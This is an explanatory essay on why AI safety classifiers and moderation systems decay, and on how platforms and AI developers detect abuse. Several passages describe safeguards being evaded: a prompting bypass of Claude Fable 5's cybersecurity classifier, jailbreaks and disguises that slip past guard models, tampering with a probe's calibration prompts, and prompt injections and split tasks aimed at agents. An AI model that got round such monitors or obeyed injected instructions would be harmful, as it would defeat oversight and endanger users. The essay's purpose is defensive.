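Suppose a classifier scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in its first four months. Its area under time is 0.75, the mean of the averages for neighbouring months (0.85, 0.75 and 0.65). But anyone relying on the classifier next month should expect a score of about 0.60 or worse. A classifier that scored a steady 0.75 would have the same area under time, so the monthly scores need to be published as well.

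The monthly scores also affect which classifier to choose. Over two years, a deep-learning system had a larger area under time than DREBIN (0.64 against 0.58), but DREBIN was better for the first few months, so an operator who retrains often might reasonably prefer it. However, the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

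### Six months of Italian tweets

Researchers ran a similar test for Contro l'odio. They trained two classifiers on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested them on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each, from September 2018 to February 2019. One was a support vector machine, an older method of the kind the service used. The other was AlBERTo, a language model trained on Italian tweets.

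AlBERTo's F1 score for hate speech fell from 0.557 in September to 0.330 in February, and the older method's fell from 0.540 to 0.256. Not all of the fall in F1 is evidence of decay, because annotators labelled 32.5% of the September tweets as hateful but only 8.6% of the February ones, and that change alone would have lowered precision.

AlBERTo's precision fell from 0.60 to 0.22. The published figures imply that it would have fallen to about 0.23 even if recall and the false-positive rate had stayed at their September levels. The false-positive rate rose from roughly 17% to 24%, but recall also rose, from 54% to 71%. Nearly all of the fall in F1 therefore came from the smaller share of hate speech. Some of the drop in that share may have come from the annotators, whose guidelines used examples from earlier years.

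Comparing versions trained on different data in the same month is more informative. In February, a version of AlBERTo trained on about 10,000 tweets from the previous five months scored 0.429, compared with 0.330 for the version trained on the older collection. The two training sets were about the same size, so using more recent tweets helped. The newer version made far fewer false alarms but found only 54% of the hate speech, compared with 71% for the older version. Adding the old tweets to the recent ones lowered the score slightly, to 0.407.

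### Noticing that a classifier has decayed

An operator can measure these changes only with fresh labels, which take time and money to collect. Drift detectors compare recent material with a reference sample to find earlier warning signs. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ran several detectors at once. One measured changes in general language, using the frequencies of short strings of letters. Others tracked attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, how much toxicity it predicted, and the share of comments that were toxic but that it missed.

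In the first test, a classifier trained on older material from Civil Comments, a collection of public comments, was run on 6,500 comments from 2017. The measure of change in general language reached 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking someone's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points and the share of missed toxic comments by 1.2 points, and both increases set off alarms. The general measure barely registered this important change because it averaged over all the traffic, and the change affected only a small part of it.

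Xin and colleagues then updated the classifier with 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because the classifier was likely to get them wrong. For comparison, they updated another copy with 800 comments chosen at random, balanced between toxic and harmless. They repeated the experiment with a classifier trained on the Jigsaw collection and tested on DynaHate, a collection that people had written specifically to fool classifiers.

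| Recall on toxic comments | No update | Random update | Targeted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 84.5% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| DynaHate | 71.1% | 81.7% | 85.2% |

On DynaHate, where the gain was larger, the accuracy figures imply that the classifier's false-positive rate rose from about 63% to 71% after the targeted update, so part of the gain came from flagging more text, hateful or not. The updated classifiers also had new thresholds, set on recent data to aim for 85% recall, which alone may have raised recall. On Civil Comments the false-positive rate stayed at about 21%, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the update helped.

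A company would have trouble copying the most useful alarm, a count of the toxic comments the classifier missed. Xin and colleagues could count them because they knew which comments were toxic. A live service would have to wait for later reviews or use indirect signs, which can fail when a classifier gives wrong answers with high confidence. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a detector that caught an artificial influx of jailbreaks in 17 of 20 runs. But one classifier gave some attacks scores that looked just like those of safe prompts, so there was nothing unusual in its scores to detect.

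### The retraining trap

Retraining on recent decisions by human reviewers is the obvious response to decay, but the new classifier can inherit the old one's blind spots because reviewers mostly see what the old one flagged.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 harmful posts of a familiar kind and 100 of a new kind. Its classifier flags 900 of the familiar posts and 5 of the new ones, and reviewers confirm that all of them are harmful. The new kind makes up 9% of the harmful posts but only 0.6% of the harmful examples available for retraining. If the platform also assumes that unflagged posts are harmless, it adds the other 95 new posts to the training data with the wrong label, and the next classifier learns to treat similar posts as harmless. Measured precision is still 100%, because it counts only flagged posts.

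*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) shows how much precision and recall can differ on a real platform. Human annotators agreed with 83.7% of the social network Bluesky's labels. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, Bluesky had flagged only 22.2% of those the annotators judged unsafe. The second figure is rough, because a sample that size contains few harmful posts and the annotators may have used a different standard from Bluesky's. Still, nobody could have discovered the low recall by checking only flagged posts, however many they checked.

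The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of all content, including posts the classifier labels safe. User reports help, but they miss harm that nobody in the audience objects to, such as coded posts shared within a sympathetic community. Some platforms sample only the classifier's low-confidence decisions, which leaves out the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

If one post in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers sampling at random must read 1,000 posts on average to find one. They can read fewer by sampling suspicious posts more heavily, as long as every post has a known, nonzero chance of selection. To estimate recall fairly, they then weight each sampled post by one divided by its chance of selection, so a post with a one-in-500 chance counts as 500 posts.

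*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used a shortcut to build a test for moderation systems, selecting the 1,000 unflagged Bluesky posts most similar in meaning to flagged ones. This method is good at finding near misses, but it is unlikely to find a kind of harm that Bluesky had never caught.

### The Fable 5 bypass

Companies also learn about blind spots from outsiders. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. These were separate from the hidden limits on AI development. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

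Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Amazon called government officials to share its report on the Thursday night after the release, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday, June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic objected that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

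Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the company did not say how many more.

The 99% figure is the classifier's recall on a single technique that it was trained to recognise, so the test is closer to the shuffled malware test than to the time-ordered one. The result is good evidence that a developer can close a known gap in less than three weeks, at least when the government has taken its product off the market. It is weak evidence of recall on other techniques, including those people will devise after studying the new classifier. A fairer test would use only bypasses found after training had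 finished. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to report bypasses, which should supply some, although the ones people choose to report aren't a random sample.

How well the repair works against other prompts depends on what the classifier learned. Rewording the request might defeat it if it learned only Amazon's wording, but it should block other ways of asking for the same thing if it learned to recognise the underlying task. The extra false positives suggest that it learned something broader than the exact wording, because ordinary programmers are unlikely to have written Amazon's prompts. Even then, it might not stop a technique that worked for a different task. Anthropic has proposed rating bypasses partly by how many distinct tasks each one unlocks, and it would be useful to test a repair by counting how many of those tasks it blocks.

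It's also doubtful that the classifier had decayed. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the government acted, so the gap had presumably been there from the start.

The company and the government also disagreed about policy, and fresh data cannot settle where the line should be. The company considered the behaviour borderline and very unlikely to be dangerous, while the government treated it as a reason to restrict the model. In guidance published after the relaunch, Anthropic still classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk. It expected to allow many such requests, but still blocked a large share of them as a precaution. The same guidance listed debugging as a harmless use, although debugging was among the work that the new classifier interrupted more often.

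### Classifiers that read the rules

An ordinary classifier has to be retrained when a platform's policy changes, because it learns the policy only from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a language model that receives a written policy along with each item and reasons about whether the item breaks it before giving a decision. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy text.

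A classifier gets worse when the policy it was trained to enforce changes. OpenAI often launches products under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. It can update its internal model, Safety Reasoner, by rewriting the policy, which takes less time than retraining a classifier.

A model that reads the rules should also cope better with new topics. A rule against dehumanising migrants applies to tweets about a rescue ship even if the ship is newer than the rule. Changes in meaning are harder to handle, because a language model also learned its vocabulary before a certain date. If a word becomes a slur afterwards, someone has to notice and explain it in the policy. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech that changed over time and found that results on fixed benchmarks did not match results on time-sensitive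 tests. Language models can evidently get worse over time too, even if they do so more slowly.

The best-known evidence for using general language models as monitors is from *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025). The paper compared products sold for detecting misuse with general models simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The table shows some of the results.

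| System | Jailbreaks detected | Plain harmful prompts detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard detected most harmful requests phrased as jailbreaks but almost none of those stated plainly. It had apparently learned what jailbreaks look like, and that knowledge goes out of date when people invent new ones. The comparison was somewhat harsh, because some of the products tested were designed to catch jailbreaks, not harmful questions in general. But *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found a similar weakness in Llama Guard, a specialised model built to judge content. Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain unsafe prompts but only 12% to 50% of those disguised with one of three methods absent from its training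 data.

The advantage of general models has since narrowed. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 newer systems from 17 developers. On plain harmful content, the best specialised filters and the best general models both detected 93% to 96%. Specialised filters were also typically about five times faster. General models still had the higher median detection rate on three of four jailbreak datasets and raised fewer false alarms there. However, the leading commercial general models cost ten to a hundred times as much as specialised filters.

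Neither comparison retested its systems on material from a later period, so the comparisons did not measure decay. The general models also received a short generic question instead of a detailed policy. Their better results on disguised requests make it plausible that they would stay accurate longer as new disguises appear, but showing this would require testing the same frozen systems on new traffic each month.

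Following a detailed policy is difficult even at launch. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested models on several policies at once and used a strict measure, counting an item as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a model reasoning from the policy.

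Reading a policy for every item takes a lot of computing, and in some launches OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. In areas such as biology, it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner will read. These classifiers can still get worse after launch, which brings back some of the original problem. If one fails to recognise a new kind of dangerous request, the request never reaches Safety Reasoner, even if Safety Reasoner's policy covers it. OpenAI reduces this risk by setting the classifiers to flag generously, but it would still need to check random samples of the traffic they don't flag to know how much they miss.

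### When the monitored model is replaced

Some AI monitors can also get worse when the developer replaces the model they watch, a problem with no equivalent on platforms. These monitors, including Anthropic's probe and OpenAI's agent monitor, read the model's internal activity, and the same request can produce different activity in the new model even if users haven't changed.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then updated the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. Across 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

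A common quality check would not have detected any of this. It measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, and the result barely changed in any of the comparisons. If an update adds 0.05 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but a harmless prompt that used to score 0.86 is now above a threshold of 0.90 and gets flagged.

One simple repair is to keep a file of harmless prompts, run them through the new model and move the threshold until the classifier flags 1% of them again. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim reported testing this, it returned the false-positive rate to its target without new labels. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), which simulated such changes for toxicity classifiers, goes further and recommends retraining the classifier after every model update.

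The file of harmless prompts used to set the threshold, however, needs protection from tampering. If the file holds 1,000 prompts and the target is to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the ten or so highest scores determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts that scored very high, the threshold rose so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Those tests used prompts rather than agents, but a monitor that reads an agent's internal activity could fail in the same way. A monitor that reads only an agent's commands avoids this problem, but a new agent may work differently and make different mistakes. The 52 real cases that Anthropic used to measure auto mode's recall came from agents that existed at the time. A newer agent might rarely repeat those mistakes and might overstep in ways that none of the 52 cases include. The developer knows in advance when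 the agent will change, so it can run the new agent on old tasks before release and check how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. However, it will have few examples of the new agent's harmful actions until the agent has been in use for a while.

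## Judging accounts and actions instead of words

A content classifier needs new examples whenever people change what they write, which takes them almost no effort. Generative AI has made it even easier. Experts at workshops held by Kelley and colleagues said harmful content was becoming faster and easier to produce.

Platforms came to rely more on signals that are harder to fake: an account's age, social ties, internet address and times of activity. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative-AI team, gives the example of a misinformation classifier that might look at how quickly and in what pattern accounts reshared a post, and barely at what the post said. A propagandist can rewrite a false story a hundred times, but spreading it still takes many accounts sharing it within a short period.

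### Accounts that act at the same time

In 2013 Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, and a typical attack campaign used thousands of accounts at most. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that searched Facebook and Instagram for the groups of accounts behind such campaigns.

Its design is based on how attackers do business. An attacker who has promised a customer 10,000 likes by Friday has to deliver them on time from a limited number of machines, so the accounts tend to act together. In one campaign, 450 accounts advertising diet pills uploaded photos all week from a few internet addresses. A comparison group of 450 ordinary accounts uploaded from far more addresses and at widely varying times.

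SynchroTrap finds these groups in five steps:

1. It records each action as an account, a time and a constraint, meaning something the attacker can't easily vary. For logins and photo uploads the constraint is the internet address. For likes, follows and app installations it is the target, such as the page that receives the like.
2. It counts two accounts' actions as a match if they share the same constraint and fall within a set time of each other, for example an hour.
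3. It calculates how similar the two accounts were over a longer period, such as a week: similarity = *m* / (*a* + *b* − *m*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of actions each account took and *m* is the number that matched.
4. It links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Accounts joined by a chain of links form a cluster, even if some of them have little in common directly.
5. It discards clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because Facebook's security team found that almost everyone in larger ones was malicious.

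The similarity of two accounts can be measured without looking at what they write, by dividing the number of pages both liked by the number at least one of them liked. If each account likes ten pages in a week and eight of the likes match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If two strangers each like ten pages and happen to match once, their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security specialists inspected random samples and confirmed that more than 99% were malicious, but nobody measured recall, the share of all malicious accounts that SynchroTrap caught. Facebook's other detectors had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts that month, although for photo uploads and app installations the company had no earlier dedicated detector to compare with.

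Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among those that the specialists reviewed for app installations, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owner, while 29% were fake. A hijacked account has a real history and real friends, so a detector that treated old, well-connected accounts as safe would have missed these. Banning them would have punished their owners. Facebook instead cancelled the suspicious actions and made the accounts pass a test, such as a CAPTCHA. Between 5% and 15% of detected accounts were caught again, since either the attacker or the owner could pass the test.

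An attacker can try to evade SynchroTrap by spreading actions over more hours, addresses or targets. Cao and colleagues proved a limit on how many accounts can escape detection this way, but it is too high to offer practical protection. If a detection period contains *w* matching windows, the number of accounts that can act on one target or from one address without detection is less than the number of ways to choose *w*/2 windows from *w*. With one-hour windows and a one-week period, that is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The real obstacle is money, because an attacker who spreads a campaign thinly must pay for more addresses or miss the deadline.

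The number of accounts caught inflating likes and follows fell after the first month, then settled at around 100,000 a week. Cao and colleagues suspected that attackers had either run short of accounts or paused to protect the ones they had. Some attackers may also have learned to avoid detection.

Each of SynchroTrap's daily comparisons took a few hours on a cluster of 200 machines, and the weekly calculation took about 15 hours. That was acceptable for likes, which Facebook could cancel afterwards, but it is far too slow for screening a chatbot's replies.

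### Judging an account by its connections

SynchroTrap misses accounts that act alone or in small groups. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system that can catch some of these by looking at what each account is connected to. A spammer can control how many friend requests they send, but not how many their friends send.

The system calculates what Xu and colleagues call deep features. An account's age is a direct feature, whereas the average age of its friends' accounts and the number of other accounts registered from the same internet address are deep features. The system follows links to friends, groups, photos and devices, usually two steps out, and summarises what it finds with averages, percentiles and measures of variety. This produces more than 20,000 features for each account. To limit computation, the system samples at most 50 neighbours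 per feature and draws a new sample each time it checks the account.

Facebook left the direct features out of the classifier. In an experimental spam model, one direct feature, whether a user had posted a link, dominated the results. The model flagged almost everyone who posted links, and a spammer could have avoided detection by putting the web address inside a picture.

With so many features, the classifier needed more training data than human reviewers could provide. Facebook had about 240,000 accounts that people had judged carefully and more than 30 million with rough labels, mostly from simpler detectors and user reports. It first trained a neural network on the rough labels to predict several kinds of abuse at once. The hundred or so numbers that the network computed just before its prediction served as a condensed description of each account. Facebook then trained a separate model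 for each kind of abuse on those descriptions and the human labels.

In more than two years of use, the system led Facebook to act against hundreds of millions of accounts. Xu and colleagues estimate that it reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what other methods had achieved. Those methods had already dealt with the easy cases. In the last quarter of 2020 Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts, most of them within minutes of registration, according to slides by Xu and colleagues. Still, a 27% reduction leaves most of the accounts that the other defences missed.

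Xu and colleagues saw no sign during their evaluation that attackers were adapting to the deep features. That is unusual, given how quickly people learned to get around filters on Instagram and TikTok. To change these features, an attacker needs friends whose accounts look more legitimate, which means persuading real users to accept requests. Many will refuse, and other systems can detect those refusals. The method is weak against groups of fake accounts that befriend one another, because the attacker then controls the friends' accounts too.

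### What an account costs

These detectors can make abuse more expensive, though they rarely make it impossible. Each abusive act costs roughly the price of the account divided by the number of acts the account completes before the platform bans it. If a spammer pays $1 for an account and sends 50 messages before the ban, each message costs 2 cents. If the ban comes after five messages, each one costs 20 cents, and an advertisement that earns 10 cents per message is no longer worth sending.

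The best evidence on the market price of fake accounts comes from Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*. With Twitter's permission, they bought more than 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. In active months, these sellers registered an estimated 10–20% of all accounts Twitter later flagged for spam.

The median price of an account was 4 cents. A spammer who sent 50 messages before a ban therefore paid less than a tenth of a cent per message, and a ban after five messages raised that only to 0.8 cents. Banning accounts faster has little effect when replacements are so cheap, so a platform also needs to raise their price.

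Some checks at registration did this. Thomas and colleagues paid an average of $47 per thousand accounts with a confirmed email address and $30 per thousand without one. Phone checks had a larger effect. Sellers advertised Facebook accounts at about 10 cents each without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it. When Twitter required CAPTCHAs, they stopped 92% of the sellers' registration attempts, but the sellers kept trying.

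Old accounts were easier to supply than it sounds, because sellers could register accounts and wait. They typically held accounts for a month before selling them, and one seller's accounts were a median of 323 days old. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the dormant accounts that the researchers bought. Because platforms want stronger evidence before disabling an older account, a spammer could also expect such an account to last longer and do more.

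Thomas and colleagues then helped Twitter crack down on the sellers' accounts. They trained a classifier on the accounts they had bought, using patterns in names and registrations, and ran it on every account registered during the previous year. It flagged several million accounts. Twitter disabled 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered, including ones that spammers had bought but not yet used.

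Prices barely moved and sellers still delivered on time, but 90% of the accounts that the researchers bought immediately afterwards were already suspended when they arrived. At 4 cents each, with one in ten working, a usable account cost 40 cents unless the seller replaced the dead ones, so the advertised price did not reflect most of the effect. The effect may not have lasted, since sellers could change how they named and registered accounts. Thomas and colleagues designed the classifier for past registrations and did not expect it to stay accurate once sellers adapted.

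### Account networks at AI companies

AI developers now face a similar trade in accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The largest were attempts to copy Claude through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic doesn't let outsiders use it to reproduce Claude and doesn't offer Claude in China. The company attributes these attempts to Chinese AI companies working through networks of fraudulent accounts.

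Anthropic links more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Its figures show that three of the companies used their accounts in different ways.

| Company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

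An account that makes 860 requests a day may stand out, although some legitimate businesses make far more. One that makes six looks like an ordinary customer, and a limit on each account's use wouldn't stop it. To catch an attacker who spreads requests across many such accounts, an AI company has to discover that they belong together, which SynchroTrap was built to do.

Spreading requests thinly across accounts, however, makes each request more expensive. If an account costs $10 and lasts ten days, it adds about a tenth of a cent per request at 860 requests a day, and about 17 cents at six a day. A company copying a model may be willing to pay this, but it needs millions of answers, so a higher price per account matters more to it than to someone who wants a single answer.

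When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole operation rather than individual accounts. It can also require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Similar measures worked in the account market that Thomas and colleagues studied. Disabling the sellers' stock all at once hurt buyers of Twitter accounts, and Facebook accounts cost more if they came with phone verification. Anthropic has not reported how quickly banned organisations return under the new approach.

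The networks often belong to resellers with many clients. Anthropic's earlier *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. This mixing makes detection harder, and a justified ban can cut off people who only wanted a cheaper chatbot. It also makes it harder to tell who was responsible. For example, some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic describes its attributions as high-confidence, but it competes with the companies it names, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

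Stolen access changes what an attack costs. Software usually connects to a commercial model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer and determines who pays. An attacker who steals a key pays nothing for the requests and inherits the customer's good record. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations. In another case, criminals used a company's key for about three weeks. Like Facebook's hijacked accounts, the accounts behind these keys had a genuine history, so their age and reputation were misleading. A sudden change in what a customer does is a better clue, unless the thief keeps the extra activity small enough to blend in.

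Some people who want cheap access are defrauded themselves. One group advertised discounted access to Claude, but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details to resell them.

Better defences at one company may also send adversaries elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

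Attackers can also use open models, which they can download and run themselves, leaving no account to ban. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access. If developers make resold access more expensive, some of these attackers will presumably move to open models. That still helps if the open models are less capable, but the agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new, and such attacks may not need the best model.

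### What a private chat reveals

Chatbot users have no friends lists, and nobody reshares their conversations. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* argues that this severely weakens the behavioural methods platforms came to depend on, so developers must rely on the content itself far more than platforms did. The essay acknowledges that developers can still find patterns across accounts and detect groups that act together.

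The objection applies fully to a system like Facebook's deep features, which needs a social network to examine. It is weaker against SynchroTrap, which needs only the times of actions and something the accounts share. AI accounts may share internet addresses, payment cards or near-identical instructions. The detector *EVILCOHORT* (2015) identified accounts controlled by botnets even when the accounts posted nothing malicious. Its tests included a webmail service, where most communication is private, as it is with a chatbot.

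In some cases the harm was visible only in the wider pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a China-based studio was using Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companionship or role-playing service, and the deception and the charges weren't visible in any single exchange. The fraud was much easier to recognise from the number of characters and the many throwaway accounts behind them.

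AI developers can also see some things that platforms can't. One influence operation published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 websites that looked like independent newsrooms. Readers and social networks would have seen separate publishers, but Anthropic could see that a single Claude account was writing for all of them. A developer may also see such a campaign while somebody is still preparing it. But Anthropic can't see what happens to the material once it leaves Claude, so it needs platforms and outside researchers to learn whether anybody read it.

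Account information can also settle cases where the words are ambiguous. In two such cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through, as intended, because it was meant to keep novices from building known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported regions. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields, and that the company needs to know who the user is and which institution they work for. Checking identity and affiliation could also shut out legitimate scientists without a well-known institution to vouch for them.

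None of this helps much against someone who opens one account, asks one dangerous question and leaves. That person creates no pattern, and having to spend a few dollars on an account won't deter them if they need only one answer. Account-level detection also requires records, which a developer doesn't have for customers whose data it doesn't retain. It works best against people who have to act many times, such as spammers, scammers and companies copying a model. To stop a request for weapon instructions, a monitor still has to read the request.

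### Judging what an agent does

A monitor for an AI agent can judge actions as well as words. An email that tells an agent to forward the user's passwords does no harm unless the agent obeys. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether monitors do better when they judge what the agent does.

They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, covering two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In the other, an outsider uses prompt injection, as in the email example. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations on whether they flagged the harmful transcripts at all, and whether the first flag came within a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal.

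The table shows results for four monitors based on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. AUC is the chance that a harmful transcript receives a higher score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns show the best result each monitor achieved while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judged | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: flagged | Split tasks: flagged in window | Injections: AUC | Injections: flagged | Injections: flagged in window |
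|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | none within limit | none within limit |
| Current action, seen alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Current action, seen with the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Current action, after another step had picked out relevant passages | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

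The monitor that judged content detected injections barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52, and its false-positive rate never fell below 63%. Asking it to judge the agent's action instead, given the same conversation, raised its AUC to 0.99 and barely reduced its performance on split tasks.

The design of the test explains much of this gap. The "harmless" injection transcripts also contain a malicious instruction, but the agent ignores it. A monitor that reacts to the instruction flags both kinds of transcript, and the benchmark counts about a third of its flags as mistakes. An operator who wants to know about every attempted attack would find some of those flags useful. But the benchmark's definition of a mistake makes sense for deciding when to stop an agent, because an agent that has ignored an attack should be free to finish its work.

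All the monitors were bad at locating harm in split tasks. The best one placed its first flag inside the window only half the time, and that figure is inflated because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold on the same transcripts they used to score it. Choosing the threshold on separate transcripts lowered the Gemma monitors' results by about 12 percentage points on average.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. Of 21 early flags that the researchers inspected, only one came before any harmful content had appeared, so there was usually something suspicious to find. Early flags come before the damage, but the agent had not yet committed to anything harmful, and a monitor that blocks automatically at that point may also stop harmless work that begins in a similar way. The exact boundary affects the scores more than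 it matters in practice. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the results of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

Monitors that judged actions still reacted to alarming words. Pramod and colleagues copied the split-task transcripts but changed them so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tested, these monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the copies, although the agent had done nothing wrong.

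Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools they used, so real agents may behave differently. Language models also decided where the harm began in split tasks, and two different models chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 transcripts they both labelled. The transcripts were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how the monitors would fare against people who adapt to them. The benchmark also puts every part of a split task into one transcript. If someone divides the parts among several accounts, even a monitor that judges actions well won't see the whole task if it reads one transcript at a time, unless the developer has already linked the accounts.

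## Rare violations, thresholds and false alarms

Very few people ask a chatbot for weapon instructions, so a monitor that looks for these requests has to check millions of ordinary exchanges to find a handful of dangerous ones. When dangerous exchanges are that rare, even a very low false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. The developer has to decide how many harmless requests it will block to stop one harmful request.

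### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the harmful exchanges and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 90 out of about 10,090, or about 0.9%.

In general, if *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

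precision = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the monitor runs, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*, which is 900 here, and brings them to about 1 to 111. The flag is strong evidence of harm, but harm was so unlikely beforehand that the exchange is still probably harmless.

Improving recall until the monitor caught all 100 harmful exchanges would still leave its precision at only 1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 8%.

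Platforms can achieve much higher precision with similar error rates. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company removed less than 1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and less than 0.1% by mistake. The 0.1% figure is close to the invented monitor's false-positive rate, yet Meta's precision on Facebook was over 90%. Posts that break Meta's rules are common enough for correct removals to outnumber the mistakes, whereas only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful in the invented example.

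### Adding a second stage

Most companies couldn't ask people to read ten thousand false flags a day, and refusing all the flagged requests would annoy a lot of customers. A second monitor can recheck the flagged exchanges. Even a slow, expensive monitor is practical for this because it checks only about one exchange in a thousand.

If the second monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it keeps about 86 of the 90 true flags and about 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 46%, while overall recall falls from 90% to about 86%.

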